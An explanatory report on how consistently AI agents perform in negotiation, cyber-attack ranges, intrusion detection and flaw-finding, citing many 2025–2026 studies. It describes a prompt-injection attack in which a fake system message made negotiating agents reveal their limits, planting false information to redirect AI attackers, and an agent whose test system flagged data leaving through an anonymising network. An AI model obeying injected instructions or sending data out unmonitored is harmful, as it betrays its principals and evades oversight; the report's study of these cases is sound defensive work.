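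The students seem to have exploited these habits only partly. Those who moved first averaged 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against another person. Nearly all of this difference came from failed deals. Eleven of the 130 games between two people ended without a deal, which left both sides with nothing, while every game in which a student moved first against GPT-5.4 ended in a deal. In the games that ended in a deal, first players averaged about 56 points against either opponent.

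Students offered GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2 points, compared with 41.7 for one another. Fu and colleagues think the students cared less about being fair to a machine. Students who faced GPT-5.4 were also slightly more likely to report testing how little the other side would accept, but the evidence for this is weak. Ten rounds may have been too few to learn its limits, and students had initially expected it to be more generous than it was.

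People could learn more from an agent that lets them start again. Suppose a shop's bargaining program has a secret minimum price and keeps no record of past conversations. A customer can offer a little more in each new conversation until the program accepts. If the minimum is always the same, the customer will pay barely more than that. The shop could vary the minimum or limit the number of attempts, but either change would lose it some sales.

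#### The hidden instruction

One entry in the MIT competition, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a message disguised as an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The fake instruction was to list three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, with a promise that the answers "will not be visible to me". Many agents complied and revealed the limits of what they would pay or accept.

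Whenever an opponent then offered less than the limit it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked a question borrowed from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss, "how am I supposed to do that?" In the house sale, a seller who knew that the buyer would go up to $235,000 could refuse every lower price.

This trick made Inject+Voss the best agent in the competition at claiming value. Its opponents' ratings of how they felt about the negotiation put it in the bottom 4%, which kept it from winning overall. Walsh explains that the trick works because language models are designed to follow instructions, while a person would probably see that the request was improper. The trick exploits a blind spot, as the ring attack on KataGo does. All the agents shared the same underlying model.

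A company can partly protect its agent. NegoMate's instructions included safeguards against revealing its plans. A company could also keep the limit in a separate program that approves or rejects each proposed deal, so that the agent has no number to reveal. Liang and Xu recommend a similar check to stop weaker models from agreeing to contracts that lose money.

### Why the studies disagree

Shah and colleagues conclude that language models bargain badly and that more capable models do no better. In their house sale, people typically settled at $230,000, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Shah and colleagues then gave one side or the other more bargaining power by changing how urgently it needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. GPT-4o-mini still typically settled at $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano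 at or near $235,000.

GPT-4.1-mini's prices depended on the wrong information. It settled between $230,000 and $233,800 when it had a description of the house and its neighbourhood, but without the description it settled at $225,000 every time, whichever side had more power. An opponent who knew this pattern could take most of the surplus by choosing whether to buy or sell, but nobody tested that with people.

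These findings seem hard to square with GPT-5's success against business-school students, but the studies differ in several ways:

| Study | Who bargained with whom | AI models | What they bargained over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | People with people, models with copies of themselves | Four small OpenAI models | Price of a house |
| Qian and colleagues | People with people, agents with agents of the same kind | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bayesian agents | Coloured chips |
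| Vaccaro and colleagues | Mostly agents with agents | GPT-4o-mini | A chair, a lease, a job |
| Zhu and colleagues | People with GPT-5, and each kind with itself | GPT-5 and 12 others | Property, jobs, a licence |
| Fu and colleagues | People with GPT-5.4, people with people | GPT-5.4 | 100 points |
| Liang and Xu | Agents with agents | Nine, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Supply contracts |

The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. Shah and colleagues tested only small models, so their results don't show how larger ones bargain. Liang and Xu found that the small GPT-4o-mini, which Shah and colleagues also tested, often agreed to contracts that lost money, while the larger GPT-5.2 never did when it bargained with a copy of itself. None of the six studies tested a model newer than GPT-5.4, so current agents may bargain better than the ones tested.

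The task matters too. GPT-5 did better than the students when price was the only issue, but not when there were seven issues and the students had just been coached. In the Osaka game, GPT-5.4 could not use conversation to persuade anyone, and it received the rules but no advice on strategy. Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026), in which people buying stock for a shop bargained with AI suppliers. Most results resembled those of bargaining between two people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the two sides could exchange only formal offers and the buyer bore the risk of unsold stock.

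## Cyber exercises: how often AI attackers succeed

A hacking attempt is easier to score than a negotiation, because the attacker either reaches the target or does not. Researchers can also reset the target and have the same AI system try again under the same conditions. The resulting success rates are closer to a measure of consistency than anything available from negotiations.

Researchers use two kinds of exercise. In a *capture-the-flag contest*, competitors find and exploit weaknesses in set targets to reveal "flags", usually short pieces of text, which they submit for points. Each challenge usually tests one skill. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many machines in which the attacker must complete a long series of steps to reach a goal, such as a protected database. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, builds ranges in which the attacker starts with access to the network.

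### Two ways of counting success

Suppose two programs each attempt ten challenges ten times. The first solves five of the challenges on every attempt and never solves the other five. The second solves each of the ten about half the time. Both have an average success rate of about 50%. But if a challenge counts as solved after one success in ten attempts, the first program scores 50% and the second almost certainly scores 100%.

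The first program is consistent but can do only half the challenges, while the second can do them all but is unreliable, which the at-least-once score doesn't show. The average success rate is most useful alongside that score, because a wide gap between the two means that a program often fails at challenges it can do.

CyScenarioBench, a test from Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, consists of ten multi-stage attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten, but its average success rate across all ten was 59%. If it attempted each attack the same number of times, it succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at those nine (59% out of a possible 90%).

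An attacker who can retry freely can expect to complete nine of these ten attacks eventually, while one who gets a single try at a scenario has, on average, a 59% chance of completing it.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI has run the longest public series of range tests. Its range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and ends with the theft of sensitive data from an internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

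Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

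AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. That range involves industrial control systems, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers.

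With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The change that followed was too large for luck to explain.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In the earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route, so the models had to find one its designers had not intended.

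| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

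GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt ended early because of an unrelated equipment fault. The median successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. People had spent five months building the range, and some news coverage compared that with the five hours, but the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

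Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't rule out occasional failure. A model that failed one attempt in ten would still have a 28% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance.

#### What Zero Energy did not test

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

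A configuration error also gave the attackers a head start by letting them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at first. They had no passwords, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold. Zero Energy was therefore mainly a test of moving through a network. AISI plans to test breaking in and moving through the network separately in the next version.

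Security software ran automatically on the network, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. The models could make a conspicuous mistake, wait and try something else. By the arithmetic of attack chains, an attacker's consistency matters least under these conditions. The results might have been very different if an alarm had ended the attempt.

Some defences were missing too. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. Hutchins recommends this kind of protection. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the models had only one narrow goal, to gain control of the research systems.

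Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services, employees and forgotten old machines of a real company. A real network offers more ways in but also more to search through, so these differences could have made the attack easier or harder. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the same models' results.

### Fewer lapses, more skill or better recovery?

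The 30% and 100% figures come from different cyber ranges and different models, so the rise doesn't necessarily reflect a gain in consistency. An attacker can improve by making fewer slips in steps it already knows how to do, by learning steps it couldn't do before, or by getting better at noticing a failure and finding another way.

The Zero Energy results suggest that the newer models are more skilled. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, while both newer models succeeded every time. If Sol had known how to complete the attack and made only occasional mistakes, some of its attempts should have succeeded. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses about how the systems in its ranges worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen models do there before. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more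 time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it was incapable of the attack.

Token limits can make a capable model look unreliable. AISI has a separate set of shorter tasks, six of which would take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of the six. When AISI removed the limit, the model also succeeded every time at the sixth. Its earlier failures on that task came from running out of tokens, not from lapses or a lack of skill.

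Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at all six tasks on every attempt, even with the limit, but neither model completed The Last Ones in more than six of ten attempts. By spring 2026, the best models were already very consistent at single tasks that take a person a working day, and their failures came when they had to link many steps together.

The step at which an attack stops can hint at why it failed. In its first ten attempts at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps three times. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same small risk of a lapse, a 30% completion rate would imply a 96.3% success rate per step, and the failed attempts would have averaged about 12 steps. They got further, as would be expected if a few difficult steps late in the attack caused most of the failures, but seven failures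 are too few to rule out chance.

Irregular's results follow a similar pattern. On short, separate network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. On CyScenarioBench's long scenarios, the average success rate rose much more, from 27% to 59%. Irregular designed these scenarios partly to test whether a model can recover when an intermediate step fails.

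A calculation shows why the final scores cannot separate fewer errors from better recovery. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and the attacker fails 6% of them with no way to recover. It completes the whole attack 29% of the time (0.94^20). There are two ways for it to reach 59%:

- It makes fewer errors, failing only 2.6% of steps.
- It still fails 6% of steps but recovers from 57% of the failures, so that 2.6% of steps remain as failures that end the attack.

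Both kinds of attacker succeed at the same rate. But the first kind leaves less than half as many failed steps behind, so a defender who watches for failed steps has fewer chances to notice it.

An attacker can succeed on every attempt and still make hundreds of mistakes along the way. On Zero Energy, recovering from mistakes probably mattered a lot. An attacker that tests hypotheses will often find that they are wrong, and one that repairs its own tools does so because they didn't work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt also took nearly three times as long as its fastest, which suggests that many attempts included long detours.

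There is good evidence that newer models recover better from mistakes, and even better evidence that they are more skilled. There is little evidence that they have fewer lapses, because no published result counts lapses. AISI or Irregular could count them by going through the record of each attempt and marking every failed step of a kind the model had done correctly elsewhere. Comparing the counts across models would show whether newer models lapse less often or only recover better.

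An earlier study from June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), set up several ranges in which the attacker has to find its own way in from outside before moving between machines. It judged the leading systems of the time "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That verdict probably no longer holds for the newer models, but Zero Energy does not settle the question, because the configuration error spared them much of the work of getting in.

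### AI agents and human hackers on the same targets

No people attempted these ranges alongside the models, so the results don't show whether AI attackers make fewer mistakes than people. The best direct comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a real university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to spend at least ten hours on the work. The scoring rewarded weaknesses that were serious and technically difficult to find or exploit.

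The researchers also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others and a separate part checks each discovery before submitting it. They ran two versions and scored the first ten hours of each. The version that used models from several companies came second overall with 95.2 points, behind the best professional, who scored 111.4. The version that relied on GPT-5 came seventh.

The people made far fewer false reports:

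| Who submitted | Reports | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 71 | 69 (97%) |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Three other agents | 19 | 12 (63%) |

Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing false. If the contest had ranked entrants by fewest errors, those eight would easily have beaten ARTEMIS, which came second. An agent that filed a false report in this test lost little more than the time it took to write, but a criminal who believes a false discovery may waste hours on it or set off an alarm.

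ARTEMIS did well because it searched the network systematically and worked on several leads at once, with up to eight helpers running in parallel. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The human testers varied more in what they found. Most of them found the same two weaknesses, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people.

The remaining agents show that tirelessness can be of little help. OpenAI's Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and another agent, CyAgent, stopped in just under two hours, while the people carried on searching. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck near the start. Running on GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten professionals, Codex beat two and CyAgent came last. All three used the same model, so the difference came mainly from the software that organised its work.

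The agents in this test ran on models from 2025, and newer models would very probably score higher. They might also submit fewer false reports, but that is less certain.

#### Hacking contests

Contests draw more competitors than a research study can, but by 2026 many of those competitors were using AI. The training company Hack The Box ran a relatively clean comparison in November 2025, when human teams and teams combining people with AI tools attempted the same 36 challenges in its NeuroGrid contest. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that one human team solved all 36, while the best team with AI solved 32. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster.

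Across the field, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. This may be because AI supplies skill that weaker teams lack and the strongest already have. However, teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

This result is a year old, and the best team with AI might now solve the four challenges it failed. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before. Hack The Box had changed the challenges, so the increase does not measure how much AI helped, and strong teams may simply be quicker to adopt AI.

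An AI system from the Korean research university KAIST, competing by itself, finished 18th in the general division of Codegate, an international hacking contest held in Seoul in July 2026 (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). The division's 20 teams had qualified from a contest with 3,333 entrants (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*), so the AI system was near the bottom of a very strong group. It had been seventh at one point on the first day, when the ranking was changing constantly (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*).

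The KAIST system fell in the ranking even though it didn't tire as its human rivals did, perhaps because it had solved the challenges within its ability and the people went on to harder ones. 유 also reports that the choice of which AI models to combine had a large effect on who won, so the system was competing against skilled people with AI tools of their own, which is a harder test than facing people alone. It competed four months before the Zero Energy results, and an entrant built on one of the newest models would probably place higher.

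### When the target defends itself

In almost all these exercises, the target doesn't change while the attacker works. *CyberArena*, a study by researchers at 2077AI, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, removes that advantage by having AI agents attack each other. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) describes the study's 466 matches between twelve combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

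A match has three rounds of 20 minutes. Each agent runs a set of online services and tries to steal flags from its opponent's copy while repairing the flaws in its own. It may change the services' code or restart their programs, but it loses points if the services stop working for ordinary users. Repairs carry over from one round to the next, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second. The final score gives equal weight to stealing flags, protecting flags and keeping the services running.

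GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points and won 83% of its matches. Claude Opus 5 came second with 73.8 points but won 86% of its matches. No other entrant won more than 59%. The order of the top two could easily be chance, since Opus 5 won three of its eight matches against Sol, lost two and drew three.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could all solve the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending. In the third round of real matches, after their opponents had begun making repairs, they captured flags on those challenges only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. Their opponents had closed the openings the models knew how to use, and the drop did not reflect any loss of skill or care.

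Speed helped the defenders more than thoroughness did. GPT-5.6 Sol typically made its first repair after 2.3 minutes, while the other models' median times ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. After losing a flag in one round, it lost another in the next round 44% of the time, while the other models averaged 62%.

In one match, Sol stole a flag from Claude Opus 4.8 after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service after 1.2 minutes. Opus had found the same flaw and two variants that needed fixing, but it prepared all three repairs together and installed them only after 18.9 minutes. It never captured a flag. Opus was more careful than Sol and overlooked nothing important, but it lost because it waited to finish all three repairs when a partial repair in the first minute would have served it better.

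CyberArena tested neither Astra model, so its ranking is probably out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked first, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Newer models will probably still succeed less often against an opponent that makes repairs, because a stronger attacker may also face a stronger AI defender. In CyberArena, models that attacked well usually defended well too.

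## Detection: whether an attacker's own mistakes get it caught

No security team was watching when the Astra models solved Zero Energy. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. On a watched network, they would face the intruder's dilemma, which some defenders take to mean that an intruder has to be flawless.

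### How quiet an intruder has to be

An alarm stops an attack only if the company acts on it in time. Let a be the chance that a step raises an alarm, and r the chance that the company responds to that alarm fast enough to stop the attack. If the steps are independent, an attack of k steps succeeds in getting to the end with probability

(1 − ar)^k.

When an intruder has a 5% chance of being caught at each step (ar), 19% of 32-step attacks finish. When the chance is 0.5%, 85% finish. The table shows how the result depends on both how much noise the intruder makes and how the company responds.

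| Share of alarms the company acts on in time | Noisy intruder (alarm on 20% of steps) finishes | Quiet intruder (alarm on 2% of steps) finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 72% |
| 25% | 19% | 85% |
| 2.5% | 85% | 98% |

The noisy intruder would set off about six alarms in a full attack, yet it finishes 85% of the time against the least responsive company. An intruder ten times quieter does no better against a company that responds ten times as often, so intruders need to be nearly silent only against a responsive company.

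Attackers can also raise alarms without making any mistake. Copying password hashes from a laptop's memory may set off its security software however skilfully the intruder does it. Mistakes add to this risk, because a wrong guess may raise an alarm and the intruder then has to try something else. Suppose each action has a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm that the company acts on in time. An intruder who needs 32 actions finishes 85% of the time, while one who needs 200, because most of its ideas fail, finishes 37% of the time. Both Astra models worked by testing hypotheses, so an alert defender might lower their success rate considerably.

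The formula assumes that a company responds equally well at all hours. If a company instead acts in time on every alarm during a quarter of the week and on none during the rest, it still acts on 25% of alarms on average. But if the noisy intruder attacks at a random time and finishes within one of these periods, it succeeds about 75% of the time, rather than the 19% in the table. An intruder who knows the schedule can succeed even more often.

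### The race after the alarm

In the MalwareTech essay, Hutchins argues that the most common failure is a slow response to an alert that the software did raise. Part of the delay is triage, in which an analyst checks that the alert isn't false. In many companies, the security team also has to wait for other departments before anyone can lock the intruder out.

Intruders usually spread much sooner. The average *breakout time* of 29 minutes for 2025 that Hutchins cites comes from CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026), which recorded a fastest case of 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

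The decision can be the slowest part of a response. Suppose software takes a minute to raise an alert, triage takes 20 minutes, the decision takes 30 and containment takes 15. Suppose also that breakout takes 29 minutes on average, and that an intruder who has not yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute. If a company takes t minutes to contain an intruder, the share it contains before they spread is e^(−t/29).

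| Response | Minutes to containment | Intruders contained before they spread |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything after the alert | 66 | 10% |
| AI triages in one minute, people do the rest | 47 | 20% |
| Software disconnects the machine within a minute of the alert | 2 | 93% |

Faster triage helps, but most of the delay comes after it. The example also assumes that the first alert comes as soon as the intruder gets in, which favors the company. An intruder who raises no alarm for the first 20 minutes has a 50% chance of spreading before the response begins.

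CrowdStrike, which sells security products, presents the falling breakout time as evidence that AI is speeding up attackers. Hutchins points out that breakout times were already dropping before generative AI came into wide use, and finds little evidence that AI caused the later drop. The cause matters less to defenders than the drop itself, which leaves them less time to catch an intruder before it moves to other systems.

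A company that loses this first race can still stop the attack. Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra more than five hours even on its fastest attempt, so a company that needed three hours to respond could have interrupted it. But the response has to cover everything the intruder has touched. Hutchins describes security teams wiping the laptop that triggered the alert without realising the intruder has already moved to another machine. If the company doesn't also change the stolen passwords, the intruder can use them to get back in. Companies often put this off because changing a password may interrupt services that depend on it.

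Too many alerts can make analysts less likely to catch an intruder. Suppose an intruder sets off six alerts in a day and analysts have time to check 100, picked at random. If the software raises 200 alerts in total, the analysts have a 98% chance of checking at least one of the six. If the company turns on every alert and gets 1,000, the chance falls to 47%. This problem may grow as companies use AI agents for ordinary work. According to CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report*, activity by AI agents now gives its investigators 2.5 times as many leads as activity by people, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a program doing its job.

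### Scores for evasion

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on several hacking measures but was barely better at avoiding detection. In tests by Irregular, Astra's average success rate on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, compared with 85% for Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%.

Lapses alone probably don't explain GPT-6 Astra's low evasion score. Irregular's short tasks covered evasion and two other areas, and the model succeeded every time in the other two. It never solved two of the 22 tasks, so both must have been evasion tasks. This suggests a missing skill or a blind spot.

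We can't use the score directly in the detection formula. A model that fails 48% of the test problems won't necessarily raise an alarm on 48% of its steps in a real network, where many steps are routine and the security software may be better or worse than in the test.

Maschmeyer thinks AI is poor at deception, and this result fits that view better than the recent jump in attacking ability does. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But the comparison covers only two models from one company, and a later model could improve at evasion as suddenly as GPT-6 Astra improved at long attacks.

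### Exercises with somebody watching

Few tests have shown what happens when an AI attacker faces a defender who can respond. *ZERO-APT* (2026), which describes a test system with an AI defender, notes that earlier studies used targets "that perform no detection, no response, and no counteraction". AISI has said the same of its own earlier ranges, which also did not penalize attackers for setting off alerts.

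Even the university exercise in which ARTEMIS competed with ten professionals lacked a normal defence. Lin and colleagues explain that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would otherwise have blocked, so both people and programs could set off alarms without consequences. Working on many leads at once might have badly hurt ARTEMIS's results if the staff had blocked whatever looked suspicious.

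*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an AI attacker on a network with an active AI defender. The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, work slowly and blend in with normal traffic. But it scanned for open services and tried large numbers of passwords, and the defender readily detected the resulting flood of alerts. This matches Irregular's finding that evasion is a weak point.

The researchers warn that their study probably overestimates how well the defender would detect a quieter opponent. They also found that having a defender did not guarantee a good defence. They tried two models in that role, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller alias2-mini, in two simulated networks, and the models' performance depended on the network and on the quality of their actions. In the formula, a defender that detects nearly everything can still have a low r if it responds badly.

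A test should therefore record detection and outcome separately. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) does this in exercises where Claude Opus 4.6 imitates five different hacking groups. The defender, also an AI, starts 30 minutes before the attacker and examines alerts, login records and network traffic. The researchers record how long detection takes, what triggered it, and how many machines the attacker compromises. If the defender spotted an attacker in two minutes but the attacker still took over the network, the attack would count as both detected and successful. The head start favours the defender, since a real company seldom knows when to start looking for an attack.

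ZERO-APT tests attackers against three levels of defence. At the weakest, the defender has no detection rules and must pick out the attack from records full of ordinary activity. At the middle level, it has four detection rules and records with the ordinary activity removed. At the strongest, it also knows the attacker's methods. Comparing the levels shows how much a given attacker depends on a weak opponent. However, ordinary activity hides real intruders, so the two stronger levels leave out a large part of what makes triage slow.

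Exercises that score defenders on speed also need to penalize unnecessary disruption, because otherwise a defender could win every time by disconnecting every machine. *BlueSTAR* (2026) proposes a score that falls as the attacker gains footholds, falls further if a critical system is harmed, and penalizes isolating or restarting machines where the attacker isn't active. Under this score, a defender that stops the attacker in the first minute does better than one that waits ten minutes, even if both end up with a clean network.

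#### Decoys

Decoys can produce alarms that a company can trust. Almost nobody has an honest reason to open a fake file of passwords, so software can disconnect the user without waiting for an analyst. Decoys therefore raise r as well as a.

According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), defenders can also redirect an AI attacker without access to its model by planting false information in a document or a tool's output. But a trap that fools one model may not fool the next, so a decoy that raises an alarm when an attacker accesses it is more reliable than one that has to mislead the attacker.

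#### An agent that set off a real alarm

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team testing an AI agent on that system began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI had given the agent access to the open internet and switched off the developer's filters against dangerous behaviour.

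Few companies could react so quickly. The people who received the alarm were already running the agent, knew where to look, and didn't need another department's permission. Even so, data had begun to leave before the review started.

### What real campaigns show

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude's invented login details could have alerted defenders, because a login with a made-up password fails. But Maschmeyer attributes the campaign's many failures to the group's almost complete reliance on well-known, freely available tools, which well-equipped defenders can easily detect. He cites the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who expected existing detection methods to work against them. If so, the attackers' choice of tools hurt them more than Claude's errors did. Anthropic's report gave few technical details that would let others check this, and some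 researchers criticised it for that.

Anthropic itself detected the campaign. The hackers were using its service, so the company could see what they asked Claude to do, even though they had told Claude they worked for a security firm. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no AI company can see their requests, so the victims have to notice the attack themselves.

Attackers have since moved in that direction. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC had seen a sharp increase in such attacks since September 2026. The attackers were combining tools originally made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They were faster and searched more exhaustively than people working without such tools, and each attack cost little. The NCSC found that the weaknesses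 they exploited were not new. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruder a foothold for further work.

The NCSC also found the tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be quieter. They still did damage, as expected from the arithmetic when companies respond slowly or don't look at their alerts. According to Martin, one such tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

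Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agency gives the example of a forgotten key, a digital credential that somebody left exposed. Such a key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI attacker can find it in minutes. An attacker is now much more likely to exploit this mistake, though it is no more common than before.

These accounts cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose half of all intruders are noisy and half are quiet, and that 81% of the noisy ones and 15% of the quiet ones are caught, as in the 5% and 0.5% cases above. Noisy intruders would then make up 84% of the known cases. An agency that studied those cases would conclude that most intruders are easy to detect, because it had never seen most of the quiet ones. The bias is probably smaller for ransomware than for espionage, because a ransomware victim receives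 a demand for money, while a successful spy may never be discovered.

Publicity is another source of bias. Hutchins complains that every attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing does not. He recalls that security companies spent weeks discussing "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. Maschmeyer is collecting threat reports to look for such biases.

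Researchers running controlled exercises know about every attack they launch, including those that go undetected. The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was noisy too, so the NCSC's observation probably doesn't just reflect which intruders get caught. However, that study dates from April 2026, and neither it nor the NCSC's cases show how much noise the models that solved Zero Energy would make against a defender who was looking for them.

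## Finding software flaws: who gains from tireless search

A software flaw is often a mistake that a programmer made years ago. NSS, the library that handles encryption in the Firefox browser, had room for only 22 optional features of a connection when there were 23, probably because somebody had added a feature and forgotten to raise the limit. A connection that used all 23 made the program write into neighbouring memory, which can sometimes let an attacker take control. Anthropic (2026) lists the flaw on a public dashboard of those its Claude models have found.

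A lapse in code remains in every copy of the program until somebody fixes it, so an attacker can find it years later, whereas an analyst's missed alert does harm only if an intruder is there that night. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* cites a RAND finding that the code attackers write to exploit *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. In the defender's formula, q is the chance that an opponent exploits a given lapse, and for a lapse in code it keeps growing with time.

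Searching can also find flaws that aren't lapses. Some exist because a programmer never learned about a danger, and others are in code that was safe until somebody else used it in a new way.

### How a program searches

Attackers and defenders have long used *fuzzers*, programs that send a huge number of inputs to other software and watch for crashes. A fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them to reach more. The software being tested usually runs with extra checks that stop it as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't.

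Fuzzers can run continuously, but their random changes to inputs rarely meet very specific conditions. If a file must begin with a particular four-byte code, a random guess is right about once in four billion tries. A language model can read the software's source, find the required code and write a script that produces a suitable file. It may also find a line that copies data without checking the length and work out an input that reaches that line, and if the software crashes on that input, the crash confirms the flaw.

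Tireless search is therefore much older than language models. What they added was mainly skill at reading code.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems built by seven teams ran without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

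DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They submitted fixes after 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the runner-up scored 219.4. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, attribute most of the gap to differences in how well the teams' systems kept running. Two rivals did well early on and then faded, probably because one project, the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and crashed their systems. Another team's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Consistency did affect the result, but mainly through breakdowns of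 whole systems, and much less through small slips in the search for flaws.

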